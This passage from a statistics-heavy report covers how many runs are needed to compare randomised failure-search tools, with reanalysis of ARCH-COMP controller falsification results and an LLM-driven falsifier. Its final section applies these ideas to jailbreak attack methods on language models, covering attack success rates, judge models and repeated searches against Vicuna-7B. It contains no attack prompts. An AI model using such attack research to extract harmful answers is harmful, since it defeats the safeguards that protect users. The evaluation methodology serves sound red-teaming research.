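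Correcting for multiple tests raises the minimum number of runs. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which requires at least six runs per method. With 45 tests, it requires seven. The number of problems matters too. A sign test on five problems can't give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, so it can't show an overall difference that is significant at the 0.05 level, however many runs are done on each problem.

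A study that barely meets the minimum number of runs will still miss most real differences. Suppose the true success rates are 0.9 for method A and 0.6 for method B, and a tester runs each method five times. Fisher's test is then significant in A's favour only if the successes are 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0. One of these results occurs in about 5% of such studies.

### How precisely runs measure a success rate

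To find out how reliable a single method is, a tester needs a narrow confidence interval. The exact interval for nine successes in ten runs starts at 0.56, because a method with that true success rate would succeed nine or more times in only 2.5% of studies. The same reasoning in the other direction gives the upper end, which is just below 1. More runs with the same observed rate narrow the interval:

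| Observed success rate | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56–1.00 | 0.73–0.98 | 0.82–0.95 |
| 60% | 0.26–0.88 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.50–0.70 |
| 0% | 0–0.31 | 0–0.12 | 0–0.04 |

In the first two rows, the interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

Estimating an average can take more runs than estimating a success rate. To estimate a mean to within ±*r* with 95% confidence, a tester needs about (1.96σ / *r*)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. When random sampling searches for a rare failure, the standard deviation of the time to first failure is almost as large as the mean. Estimating the mean to within 10% therefore takes about 380 runs, and 100 runs give a margin of about 20%. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reviews a family of methods that spread random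 inputs more evenly. Of the reviewed papers that tested real programs, about 46% used 100 runs or fewer, and 19% used 1,000 or more. The survey concludes that some of these experiments had too few runs.

The number of runs needed to observe rare, slow runs is calculated separately. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more runs from the slowest tenth, a tester needs 29 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, rounded up).

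### Power

*Power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the required number of runs per method is about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The formula has two parts, one for the significance threshold and one for the chance of passing it. An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if the two rates were equal. If the true difference were exactly this large, half of all studies would miss the threshold. For 80% of studies to pass, the true difference has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, calculated from the two actual rates.

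For success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives (1.200 + 0.483)² / 0.3² = 31.5, so the tester needs 32 runs of each method. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the tester needs 388 runs of each. The difference between the rates is a third as large, which alone multiplies the number of runs by nine. The rest of the increase arises because outcomes vary more when the success rate is near one half.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that both methods have the same number of runs, and that there are enough runs for the observed rates to follow a bell curve. Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation and needs about 38 runs for the first pair of rates and 407 for the second.

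With only ten runs of each method, Fisher's test has about 15% power to distinguish success rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The few studies that do find a significant difference will exaggerate it, because the smallest gap that can be significant is five successes, or 50 percentage points, while the true gap is 30.

A similar calculation works for the probability of superiority, *P*. If the methods are identical and make *n* runs each, the share of pairs that one of them wins has a standard deviation of about √(1/(6*n*)). For 80% power, *P* must lie 1.96 + 0.84 of these standard deviations from one half, so

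*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (6(*P* − 0.5)²)

This gives about 30 runs per method when *P* = 0.71 (the usual threshold for a "large" effect), 67 when *P* = 0.64 ("medium") and 364 when *P* = 0.56 ("small"). The formula assumes that there are few ties and that the share of pairs varies about as much as it would between identical methods.

The second assumption is slightly wrong for A and B. Each run of B either beats nearly every run of A or loses to nearly all of them, so the share varies more than the formula assumes. The formula gives 91 runs for their observed value of 0.62, but the tester needs about 98. The next table shows how many runs the tester needs for each of four ways of comparing the same two methods, treating the values observed in ten runs as the true ones.

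| What the tester compares | A | B | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 20 evaluations | 0% | 60% | 10 |
| Success within 100 evaluations | 90% | 60% | 38 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.38 | 0.62 | 98 |
| Mean evaluations spent, up to 100 per run | 53.8 | 44.8 | 273 |

The difference in means is the hardest to detect because it is only 9 evaluations, while the standard deviations between runs are 23 for A and 48 for B. The tester can't choose a measure just because it needs the fewest runs. Success within 20 evaluations is the right measure only if the tester will stop searches that early, and the tester has to choose the measure before the new runs begin.

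The observed difference is also a poor basis for planning. If the true success rates were 0.85 and 0.70, which ten runs can't rule out, the formula would require 121 runs per method instead of 32. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A study planned for that difference has even more power to detect larger ones, and missing a smaller one would have little practical effect.

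### Thirty runs or a thousand

Researchers often use a conventional number instead, usually 30 or 50 according to Campelo and Takahashi. Arcuri and Briand trace the number 30 to behavioural science and know of no evidence that it suits randomised algorithms in software engineering. They recommend at least 1,000 runs of each method on each problem, and ask researchers who make fewer to give their reasons and the total computing time. Stopping at 30 runs is hard to justify if they took only an hour altogether.

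This is good advice for fast targets but impractical for slow ones. At 13 minutes per simulation, a thousand runs of 100 simulations each would take one computer almost two and a half years, for just one method on one problem. Arcuri and Briand accept such exceptions and give embedded systems testing as an example.

Campelo and Takahashi object to very large samples because they make trivial differences statistically significant. With 1,000 runs per method, a study has 80% power to detect a probability of superiority of just 0.54, which a slight difference in tuning could produce. A thousand runs do no harm if the tester also reports the effect size, as Arcuri and Briand recommend, so the two positions are compatible. If the claim concerns a whole class of problems, though, it is better to test more problems than to add runs on each one.

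Enough runs to compare two methods may be too few to pick the best of many. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, studied this with 33 well-tuned versions of the evolutionary method CMA-ES. They had 200 runs of each version on each of 24 test functions and treated the mean of the 200 as its true performance. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples, picked the version with the best sample mean, and checked its true performance. Even with 50 runs per version, the one selected could be 10% or more worse than the best on some functions. Fifteen runs, the number suggested by a popular benchmarking platform, were not enough to rank optimisers reliably.

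On one function, a small share of very bad runs caused this. If a version gets stuck in 10% of its runs, a sample of 15 has a 21% chance of containing no stuck run, and its mean then looks far too good. Among 33 such versions, about seven will have a sample with no stuck runs, and the apparent winner will probably be one of them. The 33 versions performed similarly, so picking the best one is harder than most comparisons between different methods. Testers face the same task when they try dozens of settings for a search method and keep the best.

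### Fixing the accuracy in advance

Noori and colleagues start from the accuracy that the tester wants. If the estimated success rate should be within *e* of the true one, the number of runs should be at least

*n* ≥ (1/*e*)² − 4

To estimate a success rate to within *e* at about 95% confidence, 1/*e*² − 4 runs are enough, which is 96 runs for an error of 0.10 and 396 for an error of 0.05. This bound follows from a common approximation to the 95% interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data. If *p̃* is the resulting success rate and *n* is the number of runs, the interval extends 2√(*p̃*(1 − *p̃*) / (*n* + 4)) to either side of *p̃*. Since *p̃*(1 − *p̃*) is at most 1/4, this margin is at most 1/√(*n* + 4), which is no larger than *e* when *n* ≥ 1/*e*² − 4.

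Because the bound covers the worst case, a success rate of one half, it can require more runs than necessary. For a margin of 0.05 around a rate of 0.9, about 140 runs are enough. But the tester only has an estimate of the rate after some runs, which is a reason to adjust the number of runs during the experiment.

An error that seems small for the success rate can be large for a measure of effort. Take the number of repeats that gives a 99% chance of at least one success, ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*). A small error *e* in *p* changes this number by a fraction of roughly

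*e* / [(1 − *p*) × (−ln(1 − *p*))]

A small error *e* in the success rate changes the estimated number of repeats by a fraction of about 2.9*e* at a success rate of 0.5 and 10.5*e* at 0.1. If the estimated success rate from 96 runs is 0.1, the margin is about 0.06, so the true rate may be between 0.04 and 0.16, and the number of repeats needed may be between 27 and 113 rather than the estimated 44. To get this number right to within 10%, the tester has to know the success rate to within 0.0095, which takes about 4,000 runs. This is why Noori and colleagues needed thousands of runs in their simulations of methods that rarely succeed.

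Their adaptive rule uses the bound to adjust the number of runs as results come in, until the chosen measure is accurate enough. It can stop early on easy cases and allow more runs for solvers that rarely succeed. They tested it on satisfiability problems, in which a solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. The rule helped them compare solvers and tune the solvers' settings without drawing conclusions too early.

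Stopping once the estimate reaches a chosen accuracy is much safer than stopping once the difference is significant, because the width of the interval doesn't depend on which method is ahead. Some risk remains for success rates, because the interval is narrower when the observed rate is near 0 or 1. A lucky or unlucky start can therefore end the experiment early and leave an estimate that is too extreme. Setting a minimum number of runs reduces this risk.

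### Stopping when the results look symmetrical

Eftimov and Korošec (2025) proposed a stopping rule based on the shape of the results. After some initial runs, the tester temporarily removes outliers and calculates the *skewness* of the remaining final scores, which is the average cubed difference from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for symmetrical results and positive when there is a long tail to the right. The tester stops if it is close enough to zero, and otherwise makes another run and checks again. The permitted distance from zero was between 0.05 and 0.2.

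In *Adaptive Estimation of the Number of Algorithm Runs in Stochastic Optimization* (2025), Eftimov and Korošec used 5,748,000 runs of numerical optimisers to test a rule that estimates how many runs are needed. The rule saved about half of the runs, and 82% to 95% of its estimates were accurate, depending on the algorithm. According to the data published with the study, each combination of algorithm and problem had 50 runs, and they used bootstrap intervals to judge whether an estimate was accurate.

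Gjorgjieva and colleagues examined the errors in a follow-up with 132,000 of these runs, from 11 optimisers on 240 problem variants. In some cases the estimated number of runs was 5% to 25% off, and the tester could discover this only by making all 50 runs. They therefore trained five types of classifier to recognise unreliable estimates from features of the results so far, such as their spread and shape. They tested these in 132 settings, one for each combination of optimiser, outlier method and skewness limit, and at least one type was usable in 64 of them. A usable classifier caught more than 80% of the unreliable estimates and recognised reliable ones reasonably well. For one optimiser, only one of the 12 settings had a usable classifier. Each setting had only 72 test cases, so even the successful results are rough.

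Symmetry is a questionable criterion for when to stop. It is a poor guide to precision, since final scores of 10, 50 and 90 are perfectly symmetrical, yet the usual 95% interval for their mean runs from −49 to 149. Chance also strongly affects when the rule stops. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, the skewness of 50 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so it is within 0.05 of zero only about 12% of the time, before any outliers are removed.

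The rule suits safety testing particularly badly because many of the results are skewed. Under random sampling, the time to first failure has a skewness of about 2 when failures are rare, so a sample that looks symmetrical is either misleading or has lost its long tail because outliers were removed. For success rates, the rule would do almost the opposite of what is needed. With five successes in ten runs, the skewness is exactly zero, so testing would stop, although the interval for the success rate is 0.19 to 0.81. With nine successes in ten, the skewness is −2.7, so testing would continue, although this rate is easier to estimate.

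Eftimov and Korošec designed the rule for the average final score of numerical optimisers, where it has performed better than these examples suggest. But they judged it against samples of 50 runs, which Vermetten and colleagues found too small on some problems. Always stopping at 25 runs would also save half of the 50, so the rule is worth using only where it is more accurate than that fixed limit.

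### Why testers can't simply stop at p < 0.05

It is tempting to make a few runs, test for a difference, and add more runs until the p-value falls below 0.05. Motulsky's simulation of two additions already raised the false positive rate from 5% to 13%. For roughly normal data and evenly spaced checks, the rate grows like this:

| Number of checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
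| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% |

The p-value rises and falls as results arrive, even when the methods are equally good. A tester who stops the first time it drops below 0.05 may be stopping at a chance low that more runs would have reversed. If the methods are equally good and the tester can keep adding runs without limit, a false positive is certain. Stopping this way also exaggerates real differences, because the comparison ends when the leading method has been lucky. Campelo and Takahashi criticise earlier advice on choosing the number of runs because it recommended this kind of repeated testing without any correction.

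*Sequential tests* let a tester check the results repeatedly while keeping the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%. One approach treats the comparison as a series of bets. The tester runs A and B in pairs and counts only the pairs in which exactly one of them succeeds. Starting with one imaginary coin, the tester multiplies the amount by 1.5 each time A wins such a pair and by 0.5 each time B does. If the methods are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the amount ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If B is better, the chance is even smaller. The tester can stop when the amount reaches 20 and conclude that A has the higher success rate. With true success rates of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, this takes about 30 pairs of runs on average.

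Another approach sets a maximum number of runs and divides the permitted error between the checks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed such a test, STEP, for comparing the success rates of two robot control programs. STEP gives each trial, up to the maximum, an equal share of the 5% error allowance. A computer then works out which combinations of successes are extreme enough to stop at each trial, given the allowance already used. In their simulations, an ordinary test repeated after every trial exceeded the 5% limit, while STEP and two older sequential tests stayed within it. STEP used up to 32% fewer trials than the older tests.

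The number of trials saved depends on the size of the difference. In one experiment with a real robot folding a towel, the programs succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and the three sequential tests would have stopped after 17 to 23 trials of each program. In another experiment, the rates were 59% and 68%, and none of the tests had reached a decision after 100 trials of each. This is to be expected, because the power formula gives about 450 for such a difference. Tests that remain valid without a maximum number of trials, such as the betting method, usually need more trials when the rates are close.

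Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop for numerical results, such as scores. It adds runs in batches, applies a permutation test after each batch, and divides the permitted error equally between the batches. With six batches of five runs per method, each test has a threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The smallest possible p-value with five runs each is 0.0079, so the study can stop after the first batch only if every score from one method is higher than every score from the other. Mathieu and colleagues recommend a maximum of at least 30 runs per method. For small samples, their guarantee covers only the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, and the comparison of means is approximate. They also describe two methods as performing equally when AdaStop reaches its maximum without a decision. That conclusion is too strong, because there may have been too few runs to detect a difference.

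Sequential tests assume that the order in which results arrive doesn't depend on the results themselves. Parallel searches break this assumption, because successful runs finish first. If a tester starts ten runs of B together and checks them after 20 evaluations, six have found a failure and the other four are still running. Every finished run has succeeded, so B appears perfect. The tester should count runs in the order they started and wait for each one to finish.

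### What it means when no run finds a failure

Suppose that *n* independent runs all end without a failure. If the method's true success rate is *p*, this has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation 3/n works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which is also why it is called the *rule of three*. It gives a limit of 3% for 100 runs and 30% for ten runs, where the exact limit is 26%. The two-sided interval for ten runs ends at 31% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on this side, rather than 5%.

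The limit applies to the search method, on this problem and with this budget. The tool built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found no failure of two gear requirements in ten runs each, so its success rate on each was probably below 26%. This result puts no limit on the share of drives that break either requirement. A method that gets stuck in the same safe region in every run can miss failures that fill a tenth of the input space, even after a thousand more runs.

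Plain random sampling does allow a conclusion about the target. Each input is an independent draw from a known distribution, so if *N* tests produce no failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure under that distribution is about 3/*N*. For the 15,000 random drives that stayed below the speed limit, this bound is 0.02%. With random sampling, a bound on the success rate of runs is equivalent to a bound on the probability of failure. If a share θ of inputs fails, a run of 1,500 simulations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁵⁰⁰, so a success rate of at most 26% means that θ is at most 0.02%. A guided search allows no such conversion, because each input depends on the earlier results.

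The bound from random sampling holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from, and the method becomes very slow when the acceptable failure rate is low. Showing that fewer than one input in a million fails requires about three million tests without a failure, which would take one computer about 74 years at 13 minutes per test.

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) tries to combine guided search with a statement about how safe the target is. The paper points out that guided methods are fast because they sample selectively, but for the same reason an unsuccessful search can't show that the target is safe. Its algorithm divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model of the score in each. It provisionally classifies a region as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest score is above zero, and as failing if even an optimistic estimate of its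 highest score is below zero. It splits the undecided regions and tests them further. Finally, it estimates what share of the input space fails and where the failing inputs are.

This estimate relies on more assumptions than the rule of three. The target has to react the same way each time, and the score has to change smoothly, at least within small regions, so that the result at one point helps predict the results at nearby points. The tests could miss a very narrow failing region between the tested points.

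## A competition between tools that search for controller failures

ARCH-COMP is a contest between tools that test or verify automated controllers. Its falsification category is a yearly competition for controller testing, and reports on it have appeared since 2017. Khandait and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which eight tools took part, with uniform random sampling as a baseline.

All the targets are simulations: the car with an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a neural network that holds a magnet in the air, a line of five cars, an F-16's system for avoiding collisions with the ground, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. Together they have 30 requirements. Each tool makes ten runs per requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. The results tables give the number of successful runs and, for those runs only, the mean and median number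 of simulations.

Most requirements come in two versions. In the *free format*, each team decides how its tool builds the input signals. In the *fixed format*, the signals can change only at set moments, such as every five seconds for the car's pedals, and stay constant in between.

### The organisers' reasons for their rules

The organisers ask for ten runs because most tools use chance, and they set the limit at 1,500 simulations to compare tools more accurately on difficult requirements. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*, explain that the fixed format makes results more comparable. But it has the drawback that tools based on optimisation compete only on their optimisation algorithms. In the free format, teams must base their settings on the problem, not on knowledge of the solution. The problems are too varied for a precise rule, so the participants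 use common sense to judge what is reasonable.

Teams may skip requirements, because some tools need time-consuming adjustments for each problem. They run their tools on their own machines, and the tables don't give computing times. Earlier reports included the share of time each tool spent on simulation, but the organisers dropped it in 2024 after discovering that teams calculated it in different ways.

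The organisers do not name a winner, since no tool is best on every problem. They advise engineers to choose a tool that suits their needs.

### Unequal conditions

The 2026 report openly lists several differences between the entries:

| Tool | What differs |
|---|---|
| ATheNA | Its team studied how each model works and wrote a guiding score by hand for every requirement |
| CRLFal | It had a limit of 100 simulations per run instead of 1,500 |
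| FlexiFal | Its team adjusted the amount of training data for each problem by trial and error |
| FalCAuN | It chooses from a few input values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 |
| GLLMPro | Its language model sees the original signal names, and invalid or repeated proposals don't count as simulations |
| ConBO-LS | It shares one budget of 1,500 simulations among all requirements of a target, and its results come from the 2025 edition |

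The computers and the versions of the simulation software also differed between teams.

Extra help doesn't always improve results. For the 120 speed limit, ATheNA's hand-made score rewards high throttle and low brake, which is essentially the solution, but ATheNA still found no failure in ten runs in either format.

FlexiFal uses a set of simulations to build an approximation of the target that takes little compute to run. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that they kept this set as small as possible while still finding failures. The published figures don't include the simulations they used to find this size. On one gear requirement in the fixed format, FlexiFal used a mean and median of 75 simulations, while random sampling used a mean of 1.5. The 75 probably reflects the chosen training set size more than the difficulty of the problem.

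NNFal, an earlier version of the same tool, left out even more. Its mean of 1.5 simulations on the speed limit excludes all the simulations that produced its training data.

Some entries also exceeded the limit on simulations. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists three successes for FlexiFal on a synthetic model after an average of 7,000 simulations. FReaK, which also searches with an imitation of the target that takes little computation to run, averaged 1,723.6 simulations on one requirement for the line of cars.

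Ten runs may also provide fewer than ten observations. In the 2026 free-format table, FalCAuN's mean equals its median on all nine requirements it broke. Its ten runs on each of these requirements were probably identical, in which case they count as one observation.

### Reading one row again

Requirement AT54 is that the car's gearbox must stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the free format, random sampling found a violation in three of ten runs, after 932.0 simulations on average. ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation, found one in six runs, after 1,008.3 simulations on average.

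Judging by the means, random sampling is slightly faster. But its mean leaves out seven runs that used all 1,500 simulations without success, and the mean for ConBO-LS should leave out four. The expected running time includes them:

random sampling: (3 × 932.0 + 7 × 1,500) / 3 = 4,432

ConBO-LS: (6 × 1,008.3 + 4 × 1,500) / 6 = 2,008

The order reverses, and ConBO-LS now needs less than half as many simulations per success. This figure is approximate because the calculation counts all 1,500 simulations of a failed run towards AT54, although ConBO-LS used them for all ten of the car's requirements together.

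ConBO-LS's published mean also seems to include failed runs, which is against the competition's rule. On CC4, a requirement for the line of cars, ConBO-LS has one success in the fixed format, with a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. If only the successful run counted, both figures would equal the number of simulations it took. The published figures are consistent with a success after 373 simulations and nine failed runs counted as 1,500 each. If the mean for AT54 was calculated the same way, ConBO-LS's expected running time there is 10,083 / 6, or about 1,680 simulations, and its successful runs took only about 681 on average. ConBO-LS would still be ahead of random sampling.

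The results for other tools on AT54 show how misleading a mean over successful runs can be. All the figures in this table are for the free format:

| Tool and edition | Successes in ten runs | Mean over successful runs | Expected running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATheNA, 2024 | 1 | 6.0 | 13,506 |
| Random sampling, all three editions | 3 | 932.0 | 4,432 |
| ARIsTEO, 2024 | 7 | 554.7 | 1,198 |
| ARIsTEO, 2025 | 8 | 577.2 | 952 |
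| ARIsTEO, 2026 | 10 | 739.5 | 740 |

ATheNA succeeded quickly once and failed nine times, so it has by far the best mean and by far the worst expected running time. ARIsTEO, another tool that searches with an imitation of the target, succeeded more often each year, although its mean alone makes it look slower each year. The additional successes were probably slow runs that would previously have failed.

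The AT54 figures for random sampling and for ConBO-LS do not change across the three editions. The later reports therefore repeat the same ten runs of each method and add no new evidence about either.

The input format matters even more than the choice of summary. In the fixed format, random sampling found a violation of AT54 in all ten runs, after 47.9 simulations on average. FlexiFal and CRLFal support only the fixed format, so the organisers copied their results into the free-format table. They could do this legitimately because the free format also allows signals made of constant pieces. But FlexiFal then looks far better than random sampling in that table, with ten successes and a mean of 102.5 simulations, compared with three successes for random sampling. When both use the fixed format, random sampling needs about half as many simulations as FlexiFal.

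The 2023 survival analysis in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* left out AT54 as too easy. It excluded every requirement that random sampling with piecewise constant signals broke in more than half of 50 runs of 75 simulations each. AT54 is therefore easy in this format and hard in the other, so a result for it means little unless the paper states the format.

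### Checking the reported failures

Since 2021, teams have had to submit the inputs that caused the failures they found. A shared program checks whether each input stays within the allowed range, whether it breaks the requirement, and whether the reported score is consistent with that result. The organisers introduced this check to catch technical and human errors. They consider cheating unlikely and have seen no sign of it.

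Validation can change the results considerably. In 2024, ForeSee, a tool that searches through the parts of a requirement separately, reported failures in seven of ten runs on CC4 in the free format, but the validator confirmed only one. The ten runs used about 9,264 simulations in total, or about 1,323 per reported failure and 9,264 per confirmed failure.

Some disagreements arise because FalCAuN checks the simulated signals only at certain moments, so it can miss what happens between them and wrongly report a failure. In the same edition, the validator confirmed none of FalCAuN's four reported failures of CC4.

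The validator can also be wrong. It rejected some inputs for the fuel controller because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees, and the rules require a smaller value. The original values were slightly below 61.2, but the file format had rounded them up. For the magnet controller, the validator rejected several failures that the organisers confirmed by hand in 2025. The validator's developer no longer took part in the competition, and the organisers had no time to find the error, so they listed the results as correct. An unconfirmed failure is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool was wrong.

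### A language model enters the comparison

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their tool, LLM-Falsifier, with the tools from the 2025 edition. In LLM-Falsifier, a language model proposes one input at a time and sees its ten most recent attempts, including the scores and how the target behaved. The main experiment used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning set to high. It covered 21 requirements in the free format, with ten runs each. To save money, they limited each run to 100 simulations instead of 1,500.

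LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a failure in the first simulation of every run.

LLM-Falsifier found no failure in any run on four requirements, two of which concern the car's gears, one the magnet controller and one the steam condenser. The lower limit probably doesn't explain this, because FReaK succeeded in all ten runs on each of the four, and its means ranged from 2.4 to 45.1 simulations.

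FReaK was the strongest competitor on 20 of the 21 requirements. It found a failure in every run on all 21, whereas LLM-Falsifier did so on 15. A tester might prefer LLM-Falsifier for a quick first attempt, but there is better evidence that FReaK works on unfamiliar targets. The 2026 edition offers no new comparison because FReaK didn't take part.

The 14 first places are also less varied than they sound. Seven are for the car with the automatic transmission and five for the line of cars. Both targets have a throttle and a brake as inputs, and a language model's training text covers those extensively. The 2023 analysis also excluded five of the 14 requirements as too easy for random sampling.

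The random baseline has a gap too. The study lists no successes for random sampling on the F-16, the steam condenser and two of the magnet requirements, but according to the 2025 competition report, nobody tested random sampling on these four requirements in the free format. The study's other figures for random sampling match the competition's exactly. Unless Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran the missing tests themselves, these zeros are missing data. LLM-Falsifier solved six requirements at the first simulation, and two of them are among these four, so this comparison doesn't show how hard those two are for random sampling.

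### Third place or first on CC4

CC4 requires the last two cars to stay at least 8 units apart for five seconds at a time, with such a period starting within the 30 seconds after every moment in the first 65 seconds. LLM-Falsifier found a violation in five of ten runs, after 58.6 simulations on average, while FReaK found one in all ten, after an average of 176.7.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank tools by the number of successes first and use the mean only to break ties. This puts LLM-Falsifier in third place, behind FReaK and ForeSee. But LLM-Falsifier had a limit of 100 simulations, while the other two had 1,500. The expected running times are much closer:

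LLM-Falsifier: (5 × 58.6 + 5 × 100) / 5 = 158.6

FReaK: 176.7

LLM-Falsifier is slightly ahead by this measure. The measure assumes restarts, which suit the tool well because its language model receives only its last ten attempts, so a restart loses little information.

FReaK had ten successful runs, with a median of 148 simulations. That median is the average of the fifth and sixth fastest runs, so the sixth fastest took at least 148. If FReaK had also been limited to 100 simulations, it would have succeeded at most five times, no more than LLM-Falsifier did.

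Neither tool is clearly better on CC4. If one of LLM-Falsifier's successful runs had failed and its mean had stayed the same, its expected running time would have been 208.6 simulations, and FReaK would have been ahead. The reinforcement learning tool CRLFal, which joined in 2026, did better than both. It also had a limit of 100 simulations and succeeded in eight runs, after 43.6 simulations on average, which gives an expected running time of 68.6.

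### Fewer simulations but more time

On the transmission problems, one step of LLM-Falsifier took an average of 81.8 seconds with gpt-5-mini, 10.9 with gpt-5-nano and 4.4 with the open model gpt-oss-20b, including the language model's thinking time. The two faster models used a low reasoning setting.

These differences can reverse the ranking of the models. One requirement limits the car's speed to 35 in the first four seconds if the engine speed stays low. Gpt-5-mini needed 3.3 simulations on average to break it, and gpt-oss-20b needed 12.0. At the average times per step, that takes about 270 seconds for gpt-5-mini and 53 for gpt-oss-20b, which makes gpt-oss-20b about five times as fast.

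Random sampling needed 74.4 simulations for the same requirement. A step with gpt-oss-20b includes a simulation, so a simulation alone takes less than 4.4 seconds on average. At that speed, random sampling would need less than five and a half minutes and might even be faster than gpt-5-mini. If each simulation took 13 minutes, gpt-5-mini would finish in about 47 minutes and random sampling in about 16 hours. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for targets that are slow to simulate.

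### What ten runs can settle

Ten runs are enough to detect very large differences in success rate. The following table applies Fisher's exact test to several comparisons:

| Comparison | Successes in ten runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, fixed format: GLLMPro and random sampling | 10 and 0 | 0.00001 |
| AT54, free format: ARIsTEO (2026) and random sampling | 10 and 3 | 0.003 |
| Magnet controller, first 100 simulations: random sampling and LLM-Falsifier | at least 7 and 1 | at most 0.02 |
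| CC4, first 100 simulations: CRLFal and LLM-Falsifier | 8 and 5 | 0.35 |
| AT54, free format: ConBO-LS and random sampling | 6 and 3 | 0.37 |

The first result would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests, but the second would not be significant after correcting for 30 requirements, which lowers the threshold to 0.0017.

LLM-Falsifier did worse than random sampling in the third comparison. Random sampling broke this requirement in all ten runs, taking 38.6 simulations on average, or 386 in total. At least seven of those runs must have succeeded within 100 simulations, because four longer runs would exceed the total. LLM-Falsifier succeeded once, after 97 simulations. This is fairly good evidence that random sampling is better on this problem, although correcting for 21 requirements would make the result non-significant.

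Ten runs are too few to rank ConBO-LS against random sampling on AT54, or the two tools against each other on CC4. The expected running times correct how the tables treat failed runs, but the samples are still small. The p-values account only for chance, so they can't show whether ARIsTEO's lead comes from its search or from how its team set up the input signals.

Small differences between means are just as uncertain when every run succeeds. In the 2025 edition, LLM-Falsifier took first place on CC5, another requirement for the line of cars, with a mean of 17.1 simulations, ahead of ARIsTEO with 31.4. ARIsTEO's mean was 27.2 in 2026 and 16.1 in 2024, and the 2024 figure would have given it first place in 2025.

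Success rates also change from year to year. ForeSee found a violation of the speed limit in ten of ten runs in 2024, five in 2025 and eight in 2026, with the same declared settings. If its true success rate were 77%, the average over the three years, ten runs would produce five or fewer successes about 6% of the time. The drop in 2025 may be due to chance or to an unreported change, such as a different version of the simulation software.

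In the study of LLM-Falsifier, the extra information in the prompt that helped gpt-5-nano on the speed limit also helped on most other requirements. On CC5, however, the model succeeded in all ten runs when it saw only numbered inputs and scores, but in only four when the prompt also included the signal names, the requirement and the target's behaviour. The p-value for this difference is 0.01, but the difference is one of the most striking among dozens of possible comparisons, so it would take new runs to show that the extra information does harm.

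Publishing the number of simulations each run used would let readers compare LLM-Falsifier and FReaK at the same simulation limit on every requirement. Readers currently have to estimate from a median how many runs succeeded by simulation 100.

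## Comparing attack methods on language models

Testers also search for failures in language models. An attack method takes a request that the model should refuse, such as one for help with fraud, and looks for a way of asking that gets a harmful answer. The requests come from a fixed list, and a *judge*, often another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or not. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which the method gets an answer judged harmful, so a method that succeeds on 30 of 50 requests has a rate of 60%.

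Each request to a given model is a separate search problem. The controller competition ran every tool ten times on each requirement, but comparisons of attack methods often include only one search per request. If one search on each of 50 requests gives an attack success rate of 60%, that rate is an average across the requests. It doesn't show how often repeated searches on any one request would succeed.

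### Fifty requests, one search each

A 60% success rate on 50 requests may come from a method that always succeeds on the same 30, or from one that has a 60% chance on each request. If the tester repeats every search once, the first method will still have succeeded on 60% of the requests, but the second will have succeeded at least once on about 84%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured where a real attack lies between these extremes. They ran the same search three times on 100 requests to Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with new random draws each time. The attack succeeded 74% of the time overall, and the correlation between the outcomes of two runs averaged 0.62. A correlation of 1 would mean that both runs broke the same requests, and 0 would mean that one run's successes didn't help predict the other's. At these values, about 15 of the 100 requests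 are broken in only one of two runs, and a second run raises the share broken at least once from 74% to about 81%. Two sets of verdicts on identical answers had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs comes from the search rather than the judge.

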